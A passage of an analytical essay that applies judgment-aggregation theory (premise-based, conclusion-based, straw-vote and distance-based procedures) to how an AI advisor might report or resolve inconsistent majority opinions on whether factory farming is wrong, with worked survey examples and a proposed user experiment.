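This kind of answer gives the shopper reasons as well as numbers, so she can decide which side she agrees with. But it is longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A bare list can also create false balance by giving a fringe view the same prominence as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note the models of the time struggled to do so.

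Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for such answers. Coverage is the fraction of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the fraction of the views it lists that people actually hold. If an advisor described Camps A and B, left out Camp C, and added a camp that denies animals can suffer, it would score two thirds on both. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, but its validity would fall.

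Little research examines how well models do this. Among papers up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose opinions counted. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those looked at the views within particular countries or social groups. The technique is becoming simpler, though. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several models of particular communities, and then needed another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

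### Speaking for a named group

If a user asks what Camp B thinks, a steerable model answers yes, no and no, which is consistent because all the members of Camp B hold the same consistent view. Many groups have no such shared view. If the user asks what people under 40 think, and they are divided into the same three camps, a model that gives their majority opinions again answers yes, yes and no. Sorensen and colleagues similarly point out that a moral theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population may still disagree about it. Steering therefore avoids the contradiction most reliably when the user names a school of thought or an organisation with a settled policy.

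The user also has to know whose view she wants. If she asks for Camp B's view because she belongs to Camp B, she will hear her own opinions repeated.

It is hard to tell whether a model has taken on the view it was asked for. Camps B and C both deny that factory farming is wrong, so a model that confused them would still give the right answer on r. Catching the confusion requires asking about p and q as well. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested how well models applied an organisation's values. In one domain, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though their decision processes differed greatly in how closely they followed those values.

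The opposite error is to exaggerate the differences between groups. A model told to answer as a farmer may rely on a stereotype and change its answers too much. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ, since a faithful model should barely change its answers to them.

### Staying silent and pointing out the conflict

An advisor that answers only when more than two thirds of people agree avoids contradicting itself, as Ruth did with the same threshold, but it doesn't answer r, the question the shopper cares about. If the shopper infers r from the answers on p and q, the advisor has led her to a conclusion that 60% of people reject, without telling her that they reject it. Raising the threshold to three quarters would prevent this, but then the advisor wouldn't answer any of the three questions.

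The advisor can be more open and tell the shopper that most people accept p, most accept q and most reject r, and that these opinions cannot all be true. It can add that 40% of people resolve the conflict by accepting r, 30% by rejecting q and 30% by rejecting p. This misrepresents nobody and shows her what she has to decide.

The advisor must first notice the conflict, which is difficult. If she asks only about r, it must think of p and q among all the propositions that bear on factory farming, and know how opinions on them combine. It must also word its answer carefully. "Most people reject r, even though it follows from what they believe" would be false, because nobody who rejects r accepts both p and q. That wording would also suggest that r is correct, when the conflict counts equally against p and q.

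Looking for common ground doesn't remove the conflict. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes systems for online consultation and fact-checking, such as Polis and Community Notes, that look for statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree. In the farming case, Camps A and B agree only on p, Camps A and C agree only on q, and Camps B and C agree only in rejecting r. Each majority opinion therefore unites two camps that disagree about everything else. A system that published all such statements would publish p, q and not-r.

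Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries of public opinion to include both agreements that people had not noticed and disagreements they cannot reconcile. They compare these summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't choose the route, and warn against treating the summaries as binding decisions. A summary that included the three majority opinions and the conflict among them would fit that description.

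### Four ways to repair the contradiction

Some users want a verdict. An advisor that endorses answers to all three questions has to overrule a majority on at least one, and it needs a procedure for deciding which.

Under the premise-based procedure, the advisor follows the majority on p and q and deduces r. It therefore tells users that factory farming is wrong, although 60% of people disagree. The self-training that made Betz and Richardson's models more consistent worked similarly.

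The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority on r and takes no position on p or q. The advisor tells users that factory farming is not wrong and offers no reason, which may sound evasive. The procedure works much better in an example from List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, where all the members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat. A third want to protect it for the sake of science, a third for religious reasons and a third for the economy, and each member rejects the other two reasons. If the legislature votes on the reasons, it rejects all three by two to one, and under the premise-based procedure it then rejects a park that every member wants. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it creates the park and members keep their own reasons.

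List connects the two procedures with two views of politics. On what he calls the minimal liberal account, a group should decide only what to do, because publicly stating its reasons may divide people who agree on the action. An atheist who wants to protect the habitat might object to a law that described it as God's creation. On the comprehensive deliberative account, a decision is legitimate only if the group can also defend it with reasons that it has adopted together. A legislature can choose between these accounts, but a chatbot has less choice, because a user who hears that factory farming is not wrong can ask why. An advisor that kept to the conclusion-based procedure would have to refuse to answer, or say only that people have different reasons.

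List and Pettit recommend that groups use a straw-vote procedure, which treats each vote as provisional so that members can reconsider when it conflicts with earlier ones. The farming population would vote yes on p, yes on q and no on r, notice the contradiction, and vote again. If everyone votes to drop the majority opinion they reject, 40% will vote to drop not-r, 30% to drop q and 30% to drop p. Camp A's view wins if the largest group decides. But in a run-off between the views of Camps A and B, Camp C decides the result. Its members disagree with each of those views on two of the three questions. If they care most about whether factory farming is wrong, they will choose Camp B's view, which then wins by 60% to 40%.

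People may also change their minds before they vote again, which is a large part of the procedure's appeal. List mentions some evidence that discussion can align people's preferences in a way that makes majorities consistent, though discussion may not be enough if they disagree too much at the start.

A chatbot cannot ask the public to reconsider, but its developer could convene a representative sample of people for a deliberative poll. In the polls that Revel and Pénigaud describe, organisers survey participants before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. The result would show what the public might think if everyone could do the same, which can differ from what it thinks now. A chatbot could also show the user the three majority opinions and ask which one she finds least convincing. This would help her form her own view, and the chatbot would no longer need a repaired position.

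The fourth procedure looks for a compromise. A distance-based rule considers every consistent set of answers and picks the one that disagrees with people least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such rules came from belief merging, a field that studies how to combine conflicting sources of information into one consistent whole. In symbols, the rule chooses the consistent set J that minimises

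d(J, J₁) + … + d(J, Jₙ)

where Jᵢ is person i's set of answers and d counts the questions on which two sets differ. For the three camps, the averages are the same as when we counted errors, because a set of answers disagrees with a person on exactly the questions it would get wrong if that person were right. Camp A's view comes to 1.2 disagreements per person, Camp B's and Camp C's to 1.4 each, and the four consistent positions that nobody holds to between 1.6 and 2. The rule therefore selects Camp A's view.

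A quicker way to get this result is to compare the sizes of the majorities. Reversing the majority answer on a question adds disagreement equal to the gap between the majority and the minority, which is 0.4 for p, 0.4 for q and 0.2 for r. Overruling the smallest majority, the one on r, therefore restores consistency with the least added disagreement.

The premise-based and distance-based procedures agree about the three camps, but they don't always agree. Suppose there is also a Camp D, which rejects everything:

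| | Size of camp | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 30% | yes | yes | yes |
| Camp B | 26% | yes | no | no |
| Camp C | 24% | no | yes | no |
| Camp D | 20% | no | no | no |
| Share accepting | | 56% | 54% | 30% |

The majorities still conflict. The premise-based procedure still yields the conclusion that factory farming is wrong, though 70% of people now disagree. The distance-based rule gives up q, which has the smallest majority, and selects Camp B's view, which averages 1.28 disagreements per person, compared with 1.60 for Camp A's. The advice a user gets about factory farming would then depend on which procedure the developer had chosen, even though both are consistent and use the same survey.

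### Which procedure is more often right?

A developer could try to choose between the procedures by asking which gives more accurate answers. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the first two procedures for a university department that should give a lecturer tenure if and only if she is good enough at both teaching and research. They assume that each question has a right answer, every voter has the same chance of getting each one right, and the voters' errors are independent.

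Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time about teaching and 60% of the time about research, and that candidates have a 50% chance of being good enough at each. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then give these results:

| | Correct decision, premise-based | Correct decision, conclusion-based | Correct for the right reasons, premise-based | Correct for the right reasons, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
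| 3 voters | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 101 voters | 98% | 75% | 96% | 0.2% |

With three voters, voting directly on tenure is slightly more accurate because it benefits more from lucky mistakes. If a candidate teaches badly but does good research, a voter who misjudges both will still vote correctly against tenure. Such mistakes help only when the candidate does not deserve tenure, so they matter most in departments with high standards and few, unreliable voters.

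With 101 voters, the premise-based procedure is almost always right, because the majority is almost always right about both teaching and research. Voting directly on tenure hardly improves. If a candidate deserves tenure, each voter has only a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of recognising both of her strengths, so a large department will almost certainly turn her down. It turns down nearly everyone else too, and is right 75% of the time only because three quarters of candidates do not deserve tenure.

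In the last two columns, a decision counts as correct only if the judgments behind it are also right. Under the premise-based procedure, the majority must be right about both teaching and research, while under the conclusion-based procedure, most voters must each be right about both. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is better on this measure for groups of any size, as long as a voter's competence on one question is at least partly independent of her competence on the other.

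Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think an earlier comparison was too favorable to the premise-based procedure. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared it with a rule that adopted a complete position only if more than half of the group held it, and they counted that rule as wrong whenever no position had that much support. Hartmann and Sprenger instead use a rule that adopts the complete position with the most supporters, so there is always a result. They find that the premise-based procedure is still better at getting every question right, and prove this for a wide class of alternatives.

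They also explain when it matters to be right for the right reasons. A city council that refuses to build a harbour because it wrongly expects the harbour to lose money has still made the right decision if the harbour would have damaged a marine reserve. But an employer that turns down an unsuitable applicant for a false reason gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. A chatbot's position seems closer to the employer's, because its users often use its reasons in other decisions. Someone told that p is false may apply that answer to questions unrelated to farming.

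The premise-based procedure depends on people being fairly reliable about the premises, and List shows that it can fail when they are more reliable about the conclusion. Suppose a space agency asks a large group of experts whether a shuttle is safe, and one of the shuttle's three parts is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of realising that something is wrong but only a 20% chance of blaming any particular part. If they vote on the parts one at a time, a majority will almost certainly pass each part, and the agency will conclude that the shuttle is safe. If they vote on the shuttle as a whole, most will say it is unsafe.

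To apply these results to factory farming, a developer would have to know whether people judge moral principles better than they judge particular practices. Someone who trusts the widespread feeling that eating cheap meat is fine will compare the public to the shuttle experts, who could tell the right answer without being able to explain it, while someone who thinks people excuse whatever they are used to will prefer to rely on p and q. The formulas can't settle this disagreement, because people's reliability is one of their inputs.

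The distance-based rule doesn't use information about reliability. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, treat such rules as a way for a group's members to reach a decision themselves, and contrast them with a Bayesian analysis by someone outside the group. An AI advisor is outside the group, so if it knows that people are often wrong about q, for example because they overestimate how much factory farming lowers prices, it should take this into account. A compromise between the camps would ignore it.

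### Who chooses the questions?

So far, p and q have been the premises and r the conclusion, but a developer could treat any two of the three majority opinions as premises. That choice determines which camp's view the advisor adopts, just as the order of questions did for Ruth. The university's rules specify the premises in the tenure case, but nothing comparable does so for moral opinion.

Even when everybody agrees on the premises, the result can depend on how finely the group divides them. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example, which we can apply to tenure. Suppose a candidate's teaching is good enough if she either lectures well or supervises well, and her research is good enough if she has either written an important book or made an important discovery. For each of these four criteria, 35% of the department think she meets it, and nobody thinks she meets both teaching criteria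 or both research criteria. Then 70% think her teaching is good enough and 70% think her research is, so a vote on those two questions gives her tenure. If the department votes on the four criteria separately, she fails to get a majority on any of them and is denied tenure.

The distance-based rule treats all questions alike, so nobody has to specify which are premises, but repeating a question can change the result. Suppose the survey asks about r in three equivalent wordings. The penalty for overruling the majority on r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because the majority is overruled three times, while the penalty for overruling it on p or q stays at 0.4. The result is then Camp B's or Camp C's view instead of Camp A's. A farmers' lobby could bring this about by persuading the pollster to ask more questions about whether factory farming is wrong.

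Survey respondents can influence the result too, as Camp B could in the farming cooperative by voting against a premise its members believed. List points out that if all voters care mainly about the outcome and vote strategically, the premise-based procedure always reaches the same verdict as a direct vote on the conclusion. Survey respondents have little reason to answer strategically now, but they might if they knew that a widely used chatbot would draw conclusions from their answers.

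These problems also affect advisors that only report opinion, since a pollster's choice of questions shapes what users hear. But a user can see which questions a report covers and how people answered each one. When an advisor gives her only the repaired position, she can't tell that there was a contradiction or that somebody chose how to remove it. A developer that prefers verdicts could address much of this by having the advisor say which majority it overruled and why.

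### How users respond

The choice between a verdict and a report also depends on how people respond to each, and there is evidence that verdicts influence them. Sorensen and colleagues cite two sets of 2023 experiments, by Krügel and colleagues and by Jakesch and colleagues, as showing that language models affect users' judgments when their output is confident but inconsistent, or opinionated. If a repaired position has the same effect, an advisor that adopts Camp A's view will lead some of the 60% who reject r to move towards accepting it. That would be welcome if Camp A is right. But a developer's choice of procedure might then bring the public into agreement with the advisor, and later surveys would make that choice look more representative than it was.

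Those experiments tested advice that favored one side, so they don't show how people respond when an advisor tells them that opinion is divided. The Stanford finding that more users trusted a model once its answers were more neutral is slightly more relevant. But an answer that people trust might not help them decide better, and a neutral answer may not include how many people hold each view.

A better test would use questions with known answers, such as the outcomes of past contract cases. Researchers could give some participants a panel's verdict, others the share of the panel that accepted each condition, and others the full positions with the number of panel members who held each one. They could then compare how often each group predicted the outcome correctly, and how confident participants were when they got it wrong. If people who see the shares adopt the majority view on each question,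 reporting the shares will protect them from contradiction no better than reporting three verdicts would. The full positions might protect them better, because each position answers all three questions consistently, so a participant who adopts a whole position can't end up with three inconsistent answers.
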